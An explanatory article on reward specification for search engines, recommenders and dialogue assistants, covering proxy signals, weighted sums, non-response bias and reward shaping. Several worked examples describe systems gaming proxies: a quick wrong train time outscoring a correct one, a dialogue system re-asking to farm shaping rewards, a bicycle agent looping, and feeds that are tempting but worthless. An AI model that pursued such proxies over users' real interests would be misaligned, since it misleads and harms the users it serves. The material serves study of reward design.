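# Reward specification for interactive systems: hand-written rewards, weighted sums of signals, and user satisfaction

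## Interactive systems, rewards and unobserved satisfaction

An interactive system is software that responds repeatedly to a user's actions, such as a search engine, a recommendation feed, a dialogue system that takes hotel bookings or a chat assistant like ChatGPT. Designers often optimise these systems by defining a number, the reward, that should rise when an interaction goes well. An algorithm then adjusts the system's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Choosing the reward is called reward specification.

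Designers usually hope to increase user satisfaction, meaning how well the user judges that the interaction served them. Satisfaction rarely appears in the data, so designers have to build the reward from signals that do, such as clicks, time spent, the number of turns in a conversation, whether the person comes back the next week, and an occasional thumbs-up.

A search engine user types a query, and the engine returns a page of results. The user then clicks a result or rewrites the query, and the engine responds again. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) point out that this cycle of request and response runs until the user decides to stop, and that people stop both when they are satisfied and when they are frustrated. The log can look the same in both cases, so it may not show whether the user was satisfied.

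Suppose a user asks an assistant when the next train to Leeds leaves. Four seconds later, the assistant answers 14:20, but the train leaves at 14:05. The user reads the answer and closes the window, satisfied.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm learns how to behave by trial and error. Most work on rewards uses its terms. An *agent* acts in an *environment*. At each step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, in which case it gives each possible action a probability.

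Rewards arrive step by step, but the algorithm maximises their total over the whole interaction, the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. From a given starting state, the value of a policy π is its expected discounted return:

V(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the average over all random outcomes, which in an interactive system are mostly the user's reactions. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a finished search is worth 1 if it comes at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. So when the reward comes at the end, setting γ below 1 mildly favors short interactions, even before the designer decides what makes an interaction good.

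In the usual set-up, the system is the agent and the user is its environment. For the train question, the state is the user's message plus whatever the assistant retains of the earlier conversation, and the action is the assistant's reply. The environment's response is whatever the user does next, which in this case is closing the window.

Li and colleagues first model the user as the agent and the search engine as the environment. The start page is a state, typing a query is an action, the results page is the next state, and the user receives a reward on finding what they were looking for. To improve the engine, they then swap the roles but keep the same rewards. The engine's state is the user's current page together with the action the user has just taken, and its action is the choice of the next page. The user's habits, which were the policy in the original model, now determine how the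 engine's environment moves from state to state.

Making the system the agent instead of the user changes little mathematically, but it exposes a difficulty. The reward is something the user experiences, but optimising the system requires its value as an input for every step, or at least every interaction, and the user has not supplied that value.

### Why satisfaction goes unrecorded

Li and colleagues assume that a system and its users always share the goal of giving the user the best possible experience. The problem, in their view, is that only the user can observe that experience. The assumption of a shared goal is doubtful when the company running the system also sells advertising, but the problem of observation remains whether or not the goal is shared.

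Operators can ask users whether they are satisfied. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, puts a one-click question under some of its videos, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The platform asks rarely because the question interrupts people. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer it fewer than 2% of the times it appears, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

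Chat assistants with permanent rating buttons do somewhat better, but not enough to matter much. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each reply. Of about 36,000 turns from 372 developers, about 200 (0.6%) had a rating, and these occurred in roughly 2% of the conversations.

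Sparse answers can mislead when the people who give them differ from the people who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer the missing ratings for a customer chat service and concluded that the customers who stayed silent had probably had worse experiences. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on predicted ratings and human coders checked only a small set of them. Kuaishou excludes some users by design, since it shows the question only after seven seconds of viewing or half the video, and anyone who swipes away at once never sees it.

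Inverse propensity weighting is a standard statistical correction for missing survey answers. *USM* (2024) applies it to surveys in recommender systems, predicting how likely each user is to submit an answer and giving extra weight to answers from users who rarely do. The correction works to the extent that the prediction captures why people don't answer. One of the most important features in the *USM* prediction is how many surveys the user has submitted before, which should identify people who never answer surveys. It is much harder to correct for a person who normally answers but was too annoyed to do so this time.

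The designer still needs a reward for every interaction, including the more than 99.99% of Kuaishou's views that come with no answer.

### Good for the user, wanted, reported, logged

Even if every user left a rating, the designer would still have to decide what it represented, because discussions of these systems tend to confuse four things: what is good for the user, what the user wants, the satisfaction the user reports, and the signal the system logs.

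These differ in the train example. It is good for the user to get to Leeds in time for whatever they have to do there, and they want the assistant to tell them the true departure time. The assistant gives them the wrong time, but they would rate the answer five stars because it was quick and clear and they don't know it is wrong. The log contains one question, one answer, four seconds and no complaint. The rating and the log both look perfect, although the user got neither what they wanted nor what was good for them. The assistant will have no record of the user discovering the mistake on the platform.

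The most familiar gap is between logged signals and what users want or benefit from. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click truly reflecting their values. What users want differs less often from what is good for them, and hardly ever when they ask about train times. Still, the user might ask for the last train home on a night when an earlier one would leave them fit for work, and a correct answer would then give them what they wanted but not what was best for them.

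Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes between a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, and their well-being. He argues against relying on revealed preferences alone, because people choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for instance, and people who have had few opportunities learn to want less than they could reasonably hope for. One philosophical reply is that well-being is the satisfaction of desire, so what is good for the user is the same as what the user wants. Even on that view, the train case remains a problem, because the user wanted the right time and did not get it.

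Designers rarely settle such questions, and some adopt a working compromise. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), a study of recommender systems, takes an item's true value to be how the user would value it on reflection. By that test, the five-star rating for the train answer counts for little, since the user would withdraw it on seeing the timetable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences as evidence about a person's values, useful as a proxy but not as a target in their own right.

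*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment that resembles the train case and bears on how often people report satisfaction with an answer that fails them. Ninety people each made five choices between two cars, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The researchers picked the last pair of cars because the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of them.

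People using the language model took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, against 3.4 for those using the search engine, and rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, against 3.10. The two groups were about equally accurate on the four easy pairs, but on the last pair only 47% of the language-model group chose correctly, against 93% of the search-engine group. Yet both groups rated their tools about equally reliable, which suggests that those who had received false figures did not know it. The ratings covered the whole session, including the four good answers, so the 4.41 does not reflect the wrong answer alone. A newer model would presumably get the cargo space right, but it would not help people mark down errors they cannot detect.

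A follow-up with 120 people raises a bigger problem for optimising ratings. This time everyone used a language model, and for some participants the tool coloured its doubtful figures red. On the hard question, the colouring raised accuracy from 26% to between 53% and 58%, depending on the version. Average ratings of the experience were 4.2 without the colouring, and 3.9 and 3.7 with it. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that satisfaction did not improve. Someone tuning the tool only for satisfaction would have had no reason to keep a feature that doubled the rate of correct decisions.

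Users may also be dissatisfied with correct responses. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by one that they do not understand. The train user might well press thumbs-down when told truthfully that there are no more trains today.

The gap between how satisfied people say they are and what is good for them is easier to see when more is at stake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with the chat assistant Claude for conversations that could leave a user with distorted beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline, as they did conversations in which they appeared to have taken on false beliefs. The rate was well below the baseline when users had acted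 on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret in the transcript. Ratings seem to reflect a harm once the user has noticed it. The finding is a correlation among people who chose to rate, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The classifiers are also imperfect, and each rating covers a whole conversation.

### Proxy rewards and weighted sums

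A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that a designer uses in place of their actual goal. Li and colleagues describe optimising a proxy reward as indirect optimisation, in which the algorithm solves a related problem and the designer hopes that the solution also satisfies users. A *hand-written reward* is a proxy reward whose terms and weights the designer chose by judgement. User ratings are also a proxy reward if the designer's goal is for people to catch their trains.

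Many proxy rewards take the form of a *weighted sum*:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an interaction signal, which can be anything the system logs about the interaction, and each w is a fixed weight that sets how much that signal raises or lowers the reward. Milli and colleagues say the linear form is popular in recommender systems because it is easy to interpret, since a designer who wants more of something can raise its weight.

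Suppose the designer of the train assistant gives 10 points when the user leaves without repeating the question, and subtracts 1 point per exchange and 0.1 per second. Compare the quick wrong answer with a reply that first asks whether the user means today or tomorrow and then gives the right time.

| Signal | Weight | Quick wrong answer | Slower right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User leaves without repeating the question | +10 | 1 | 1 |
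| Exchanges | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seconds | −0.1 | 4 | 15 |
| Reward | | 8.6 | 6.5 |

The wrong answer scores higher under any weights that penalize exchanges and seconds, because it ties on the first signal and does better on the other two. Rewarding exchanges and seconds instead would reverse the order, but it would also reward the assistant for drawing out its answers to every other question. Adding the user's rating as a fourth signal would not help, since the user gave the wrong answer five stars. The designer needs a signal that differs when the answer is false, such as a check against the timetable.

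Where such signals exist, designers still need a way to set the weights. They can use their judgement, based on what they know of the task. They can survey users and use regression to estimate the weights that best reproduce the answers, as the PARADISE framework for spoken dialogue systems does. They can experiment with different weights on randomly chosen groups of users and keep the set that does best on some outcome, such as return visits. They can infer the weights from observed behaviour, assuming that users act to get what they value, which is how the Interactive System Optimizer of Li and colleagues obtains its reward. Or they can train a model on the ratings that a few users leave and use its predictions in place of ratings from everyone else. Milli and colleagues report that, in recommender systems, employees typically set the weights by a mixture of experiments, surveys and judgement.

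## What clicks, time and ratings say about satisfaction

A designer who puts a signal into a weighted sum has to decide at least whether its weight is positive or negative. This is hard because most interaction signals can rise whether a system serves its users better or worse.

### Clicks and time spent

A click on a search result shows that its title and snippet looked promising. The user clicks before seeing the page, so the click can't show whether the page was any good. Clicks also depend on the result's position, since people tend to read from the top and may never reach a better result lower down. More clicks can mean that the engine found more pages worth reading, or that the user kept opening pages because the earlier ones were useless.

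The number of recorded clicks can rise even when people are clicking no more than before. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked a search result. The code slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Most sites log a click by sending a small request to a server, and some requests never arrive if the browser leaves the page too quickly. A delay gives more of them time to get through.

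Time spent adds some information about what happened after the click. In 2005, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, tested whether logged behaviour could replace asking people if they were satisfied, which costs money and changes how they search. Both the total time people spent with the search engine and the number of clicks were informative about their satisfaction. Time on a clicked result, known as *dwell time*, has since become one of the standard measures of search quality. A user who comes back after three seconds probably did not find what they wanted.

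A long stay is harder to interpret, because reading time in retrieval tasks varies a great deal between people and tasks. Someone who spends two minutes on a railway timetable may be planning a complicated journey or unable to find the right column. The best possible answer to the question about the train to Leeds takes almost no time to read.

*Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (2007) compared clicks and rewritten queries with hand-collected relevance judgements. This is better than assuming that every click shows approval, but relevance is not quite the same as satisfaction. For example, last year's train timetable is relevant to someone looking up train times but can make them miss their train.

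### Queries, turns and return visits

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and that they clicked more ads because the ads now compared well with the results around them. Bing's executives had set its share of all search queries and its revenue per search as top long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success.

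To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes how many users see each version, so the two factors that can change are queries per session and sessions per user. Good service should lower the first and raise the second, because people who find their answer sooner need fewer queries per session and, if that pleases them, come back more often.

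Judging a search engine only by total queries can favor a broken engine over a better one. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. A better engine might lead to 12 sessions with 1.5 queries each, or 18 in total, while a broken one might lead to 9 sessions with 2.5 queries each, or 22.5 in total.

Fewer queries per session can also mean that people are giving up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want to minimise queries per session only if users complete their task, and task completion is hard to measure. They treat sessions per user as the key metric to increase because they assume satisfied users will come back more. This assumption is reasonable, but the Bing experiment doesn't test it. People also come back out of habit, because there is no good alternative, or because an earlier answer turned out to be wrong.

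Lost goodwill can also take a long time to detect. Linden (2012), commenting on the Bing result, recalls that pop-up ads at Amazon won their A/B tests, which compare versions of a site on randomly chosen users. The ads stayed up for months before the company could show they were hurting customers' happiness and, eventually, revenue.

The number of turns in a chat raises the same problem as the number of queries in a session. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, examined 378 multi-turn coding conversations sampled from two public collections of chat logs. They report that satisfaction declined as conversations grew longer and the work shifted towards correcting errors. The logs come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones presumably need less correcting. It is also unclear how much length itself matters, since a difficult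 bug both lengthens the conversation and frustrates the user.

Long conversations can also be productive. Zhang and colleagues found that people designing software tended to branch out and explore ideas in depth, which may take twenty useful turns. A fixed penalty per turn would penalize such a conversation as much as a failed bug fix of the same length.

### Leaving without a click

Search engines traditionally counted a search as a failure if the user did nothing after typing the query. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term *good abandonment* for cases when the results page itself gives users what they need, so they have no reason to click or rephrase. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" reads the exchange rate and leaves.

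To estimate how common this is, they sampled queries from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, keeping only those with no click or further query in the next 24 hours. They judged whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind each query. On phones, they answered yes or maybe for 54.8% of these abandoned queries in the United States, 49.8% in China and 32.3% in Japan. On PCs, the shares were 31.8%, 23.3% and 19.0%, respectively.

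Li, Huffman and Tokuda intended these figures as upper bounds, because people did not see an ideal page. They judged that Google's actual results page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on PCs.

The three researchers worked from logs and could not ask the users whether they were satisfied. One of the three was watching a basketball game involving a team called IUPUI. He searched for "iupui" on his phone, saw from the results page which university it was, and put the phone away satisfied. Their rules would have classified the query as an attempt to reach the university's website, so it could not have counted as a good abandonment. Even their upper bound on good abandonment may therefore be too low in places.

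The figures are old, and search pages now answer far more questions directly. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, attribute the changed meaning of abandonment to this shift towards answer-like results. On phones, touch gestures help to separate good abandonment from bad. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, built a classifier from these gestures that was right 75% of the time, significantly better than one using only query and session data. A chat assistant usually puts its whole answer in the reply, so the absence of a click is even less informative there.

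### When people consume what they don't want

People don't always do what they want, which creates a difficulty separate from those above. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a user scrolling through a feed to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

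Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who sees one item after another and has two sides, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". System 1 reacts first. With probability p, the *moreishness* of the content, it makes the user go on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it loses interest, and after each item it stays interested with probability q, the content's *span*. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

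A session then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only for as long as items keep hooking system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These give system 2 nothing and still cost W each. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

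The term p/(1 − p) raises session length and lowers utility, because every unwanted item does both. Take v = 3 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More tempting | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| As tempting as users will tolerate | 4/5 | 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

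Two of these feeds have average sessions of nine items, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Yet one is worth three times as much to the user as the other and improves on the original feed, while the other leaves the user worse off than the original did. If the platform maximises session length, it will pick the feed from which the user gains nothing.

If that feed becomes any more tempting, the user stops visiting altogether, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the visit will go. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who one day announces that they are deleting their account.

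Engagement and utility can diverge even without temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The user has no inner conflict but needs longer to get what they came for, as Bing's users did during the bug. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length comes close to maximising utility.

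How well these results apply to real platforms depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so anyone who thinks the pleasure of idle scrolling has some value will see a smaller loss. It also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. If they underestimate how long they will be hooked, they may keep returning even when visits leave them worse off, and the platform can no longer rely on a drop in visits to reveal the problem. Habit can have the same effect, but the model leaves it out by keeping users and content unchanged over time.

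The easiest assumption to relax in the platform's favour is that it sees only session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also tracking the number of users, since longer sessions among fewer people point to moreish content. A platform could also suggest a break in the feed. Interested users will carry on, while those kept there only by system 1 get a chance to leave. Interpreting the result still requires an assumption about how breaks affect people, which the platform can't get from its logs.

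The model shows that platforms could mistake temptation for value, but it doesn't measure how often they do. As evidence of a problem, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media were no less happy than before, and some were happier. These results make it hard to treat time spent as a measure of satisfaction, though they don't prove that temptation is why people spend the time.

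The loss may also be avoidable. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) likewise finds in a theoretical model that optimising engagement can greatly reduce users' utility. But in that model, a patient platform can achieve nearly the best possible utility and engagement together by showing risky items that a user might love alongside popular ones, and learning the user's tastes from what they choose.

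### Ratings and surveys

Asking people directly whether they are satisfied avoids guessing what their behaviour means. But very few people respond, and those who do can be wrong about the answer they received, as with the car buyers who trusted false figures.

Few answers would be enough if they came from a random sample of users. *Non-response bias* arises when satisfied and dissatisfied users answer at different rates. Suppose that a share s of users is satisfied, that satisfied users answer at rate a, and that dissatisfied users answer at rate b. The share of answers that are positive is then

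sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If 70% of users are satisfied and 2% of them answer a request for a rating, while only 1% of the rest do, then 82% of the answers will be positive. Collecting a million more answers in the same way won't change that figure. If angry users are more likely to answer, the ratings will understate satisfaction instead.

When an operator compares two versions of a system, the bias cancels out if both have the same response rates, but a change in the service can change who answers. Suppose a new version satisfies only 60% of users and annoys the others so much that more of them leave before rating it, which lowers their response rate to 0.5%. Then 86% of the answers are positive, and the worse version gets the higher score.

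People also use rating scales differently. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic methods could reproduce the ratings, from 1 to 5, that 90 Chinese users gave 6,474 replies from AI assistants while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of learning. Language models that judged every reply by general criteria had correlations with the users' ratings of only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reusing a score that the same person had given in a different kind of task gave a correlation of 0.33.

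Knowing who is rating was therefore more useful than a general judgement of the reply. Part of the reason is probably taste, since some people want a short answer and others want every step. People also use the scale differently, so two equally satisfied people may give a 3 and a 4. Wang and colleagues propose a method that combines a summary of the user's past ratings with a judgement of the new reply, then adjusts the result to the user's own scale. It reached 0.36, so most of the variation in ratings remained unexplained.

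An average rating can therefore change because different people are rating, even if the replies are just as good as before. Comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones removes much of the difference in how people use the scale, but it requires several ratings per person, and most people leave none.

Because surveys get so few answers, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check the plentiful signals instead of optimising the survey results. A platform could check whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, and rely on session length only where they do. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the model, this comparison gives an estimate of the unwanted items. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.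 All of these checks need answers from the people who stayed too long, and if those people tend to skip the survey, the feed will look better than it is.

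## Rewards written by hand

Because ratings are scarce and logged signals are ambiguous, designers usually decide for themselves what a good interaction looks like and write a formula for it. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed systems that help people with tasks such as booking a restaurant or a flight. Most methods for training these systems used manually defined rewards, such as the share of tasks completed and the number of turns taken.

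### A bonus for success and a penalty per turn

A typical reward for a dialogue system gives a large bonus at the end if the dialogue succeeded and subtracts a little for every turn (one user utterance and one reply). Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used this reward to train a telephone service that helps callers choose among about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. A dialogue of N turns earned 20 − N if it succeeded and −N if it failed.

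Suppose a designer compares two policies for this service. One never confirms what it has heard, takes 6 turns on average and succeeds 80% of the time. The other reads the caller's request back before acting on it, takes 9 turns and succeeds 92% of the time. Their average rewards depend on the penalty:

| Penalty per turn | Never confirms | Confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 6 = 10.0 | 18.4 − 9 = 9.4 |
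| 0.8 | 16 − 4.8 = 11.2 | 18.4 − 7.2 = 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 16 − 3 = 13.0 | 18.4 − 4.5 = 13.9 |

Confirming takes three more turns and raises the success rate by 12 percentage points. If success earns 20 points, that increase adds 2.4 points to the expected reward, so confirming is worthwhile only if the penalty per turn is below 0.8. The penalty therefore sets how much task success the designer will give up to save the user a turn. At a penalty of 1, saving one turn is worth losing 5 percentage points of success.

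The right penalty per turn depends on the caller. Someone who wants a phone number might prefer a quick policy and call again if it fails, while someone booking a non-refundable table would gladly answer three more questions. The penalty also determines when the system should give up. Suppose success earns 20 points and each turn loses 1. If a bad line means that a dialogue needs 12 more turns and will then succeed half the time, the expected reward for continuing is 10 − 12 = −2, so a system that can end the call should do so.

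The designer also has to define success. In an example from Su and colleagues, a paid tester is told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The tester gets the number, forgets to ask for the address and says goodbye. The dialogue fails when checked against the instructions, but the tester rates it a success. Real callers have no instructions, so this check is rarely possible outside trials. They also often won't stay on the line to say whether the call succeeded, and paid testers frequently answer that question inaccurately. With a bonus of 20 for success, one wrong label changes the reward as much as miscounting 20 turns.

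### Clicks and ranking scores

In search and recommendation, the simplest hand-written reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A shopping site might also count orders and skipped items, and its designer then has to decide how many clicks an order is worth.

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues also list *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) among the rewards that researchers write by hand. It scores a ranked list of results using relevance grades, usually from human assessors. Each result's grade counts for less the further down the list it appears:

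DCG = rel₁/log₂2 + rel₂/log₂3 + rel₃/log₂4 + …

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the same results in the best possible order)

Suppose an engine returns three pages with grades of 3, 0 and 2, in that order. Its DCG is 3 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, would give 3 + 1.26 = 4.26, so the nDCG is 4/4.26 = 0.94. The order 0, 2, 3, which puts the best page last, has an nDCG of 0.65.

The grades and the discount reflect the designer's judgement. With this logarithm, a page in third place counts half as much as it would in first, which is a guess about how far down people read. A steeper discount would put more of the weight on getting the first result right. The formula also scores each page separately, so five copies of the right train timetable score the same as five different pages with the same grades.

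### A reward for conversation

A chatbot built for small talk has no task to complete, so its designer has to find something else to reward. Chatbots of the mid-2010s learned to predict the next line of dialogue, and tended to reply "I don't know" to almost anything because it fits almost anywhere. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix this by letting two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and giving each reply a reward:

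r = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃

The term r₁ measures *ease of answering*. The researchers wrote down eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary chatbot to estimate how likely each was to follow the new reply a:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

The sum runs over the dull responses s, and Nₛ is the length of s. The term is high when a reply is unlikely to get a dull response.

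The term r₂, *information flow*, discourages a speaker from repeating itself. The model represents the meaning of each turn as a vector, and the reward compares the speaker's new turn, h′, with its previous one, h:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

The more similar the two turns, the lower this is.

A chatbot could score well on both terms with replies that make no sense, so r₃ rewards *semantic coherence*:

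r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | p, q) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

Here p and q are the previous two turns, and Nₐ and N_q are the lengths of a and q. The first part is high if the reply is likely after those turns. The second is high if a model working backwards from the reply could predict q, the other speaker's last turn.

Li, Monroe and colleagues give no reason for the weights. The three terms have different scales, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that coherence has half the influence. A term that barely varies between possible replies has little effect on which reply gets the highest reward, even if its weight is large.

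The reward improved conversations. Across 200 simulated conversations, human judges preferred the chatbot to a version trained only for coherence in 72% of cases, and preferred the other version in 12%. They also found the chatbot's individual replies easier to answer (52% to 23%), but only slightly better overall (40% to 36%). Its simulated conversations lasted longer as well, at 4.48 turns against 3.40. This is weaker evidence, because a conversation counted as over once a speaker gave a dull response, and the reward had trained the chatbot to avoid provoking such responses.

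In one simulated conversation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age, and each kept answering that its name was Daniel and it was twelve. The three reward terms don't penalise this repetition because the questions are easy to answer, the answers fit, and each turn differs from the speaker's previous one, which is the only turn r₂ compares it with. None of the three terms would penalise a false answer either. The researchers acknowledge that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that matters in a conversation, and say they would ideally use rewards from people.

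### Why designers keep writing them

A formula takes little computation and gives a number for every interaction, including those no user rated. The 2016 chatbot could practise against itself because nobody had to score its replies. Hand-written rewards are also easy to inspect. Anyone who reads "20 − N" can see that each turn subtracts a twentieth of the reward for success, and can argue that this penalty is too large. Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues describe automatic evaluation as quick, cheap and objective, but only the calculation is objective, because a person had to choose 20 as the reward for success.

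Li, Kiseleva and colleagues object that these rewards depend heavily on domain knowledge, take a lot of work to maintain and do not carry over from one task to another. Clicks are useful for judging web search, for example, but a phone assistant may need a reward based on touch gestures. If the restaurant service started taking bookings, someone would have to redefine success and reconsider the penalty.

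BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, measures how closely a text matches a reference version. There is evidence that it works badly for dialogue. Matching a reference makes some sense for translation, but in a conversation many good replies share no words with the reference. The 2016 chatbot scored 1.28 on BLEU, while the version that judges liked less in conversation scored 1.44.

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues conclude from these drawbacks that we should not expect a system that maximises a hand-written objective to give users the best experience. This conclusion seems too strong for a narrow service whose success is easy to check, such as one that only gives out phone numbers. It is more convincing for a chat assistant, because its designer can't foresee what people will ask.

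### Adding hints without changing the goal

A success bonus arrives only at the end of a dialogue. A system that starts by acting at random may seldom earn it, so it has little to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. For example, the restaurant service might earn 2 points each for learning the type of food, the area and the price range the caller wants.

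The system may then pursue the hints instead of the goal. If it can discard the caller's answer and ask again, it can earn 2 points every time. Even with a penalty of 1 per turn, it gains by never finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

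Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can safely add. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a guess at how promising it is. When the system moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. If the potential is 2 for each detail the service has recorded, and 0 once the call is over, then recording three details earns 6 points and ending the call takes them away. Discarding a detail loses 2 points, so discarding it and asking for it again gains nothing overall.

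The same cancellation happens for any potential that is 0 at the end and for any discount factor. Over a whole dialogue, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

In potential-based reward shaping, the total added reward depends only on the starting state, so it changes the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. The system still gets feedback earlier, which speeds up learning if the potential is a reasonable guess at the value of each state. A poor guess can slow learning down.

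Ng and colleagues also show that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment cannot be sure that any other added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. The only other safe change is to multiply the original reward by a positive factor.

A turn penalty does not have this form, and a designer who adds one only to speed up training also changes the goal. A penalty of one point per turn takes N points off a dialogue of N turns, and N depends on the policy. Because dialogues end and the system can influence when, the penalty rewards it for ending them sooner. If dialogues went on forever, a fixed penalty per turn would affect every policy equally. In the restaurant example, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 was enough to change which policy was better.

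Potential-based shaping preserves the goal set by the original reward, even if that goal is mistaken. If the service receives a reward whenever the caller sounds happy, good shaping will help it learn sooner to give callers wrong addresses that please them.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers set reward values informally. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

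In a test of hand-written rewards, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose an algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

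Participants could have given 1 point for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. This reward matches the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted one that failed to express the task, because its best policy did not solve every layout of the grid.

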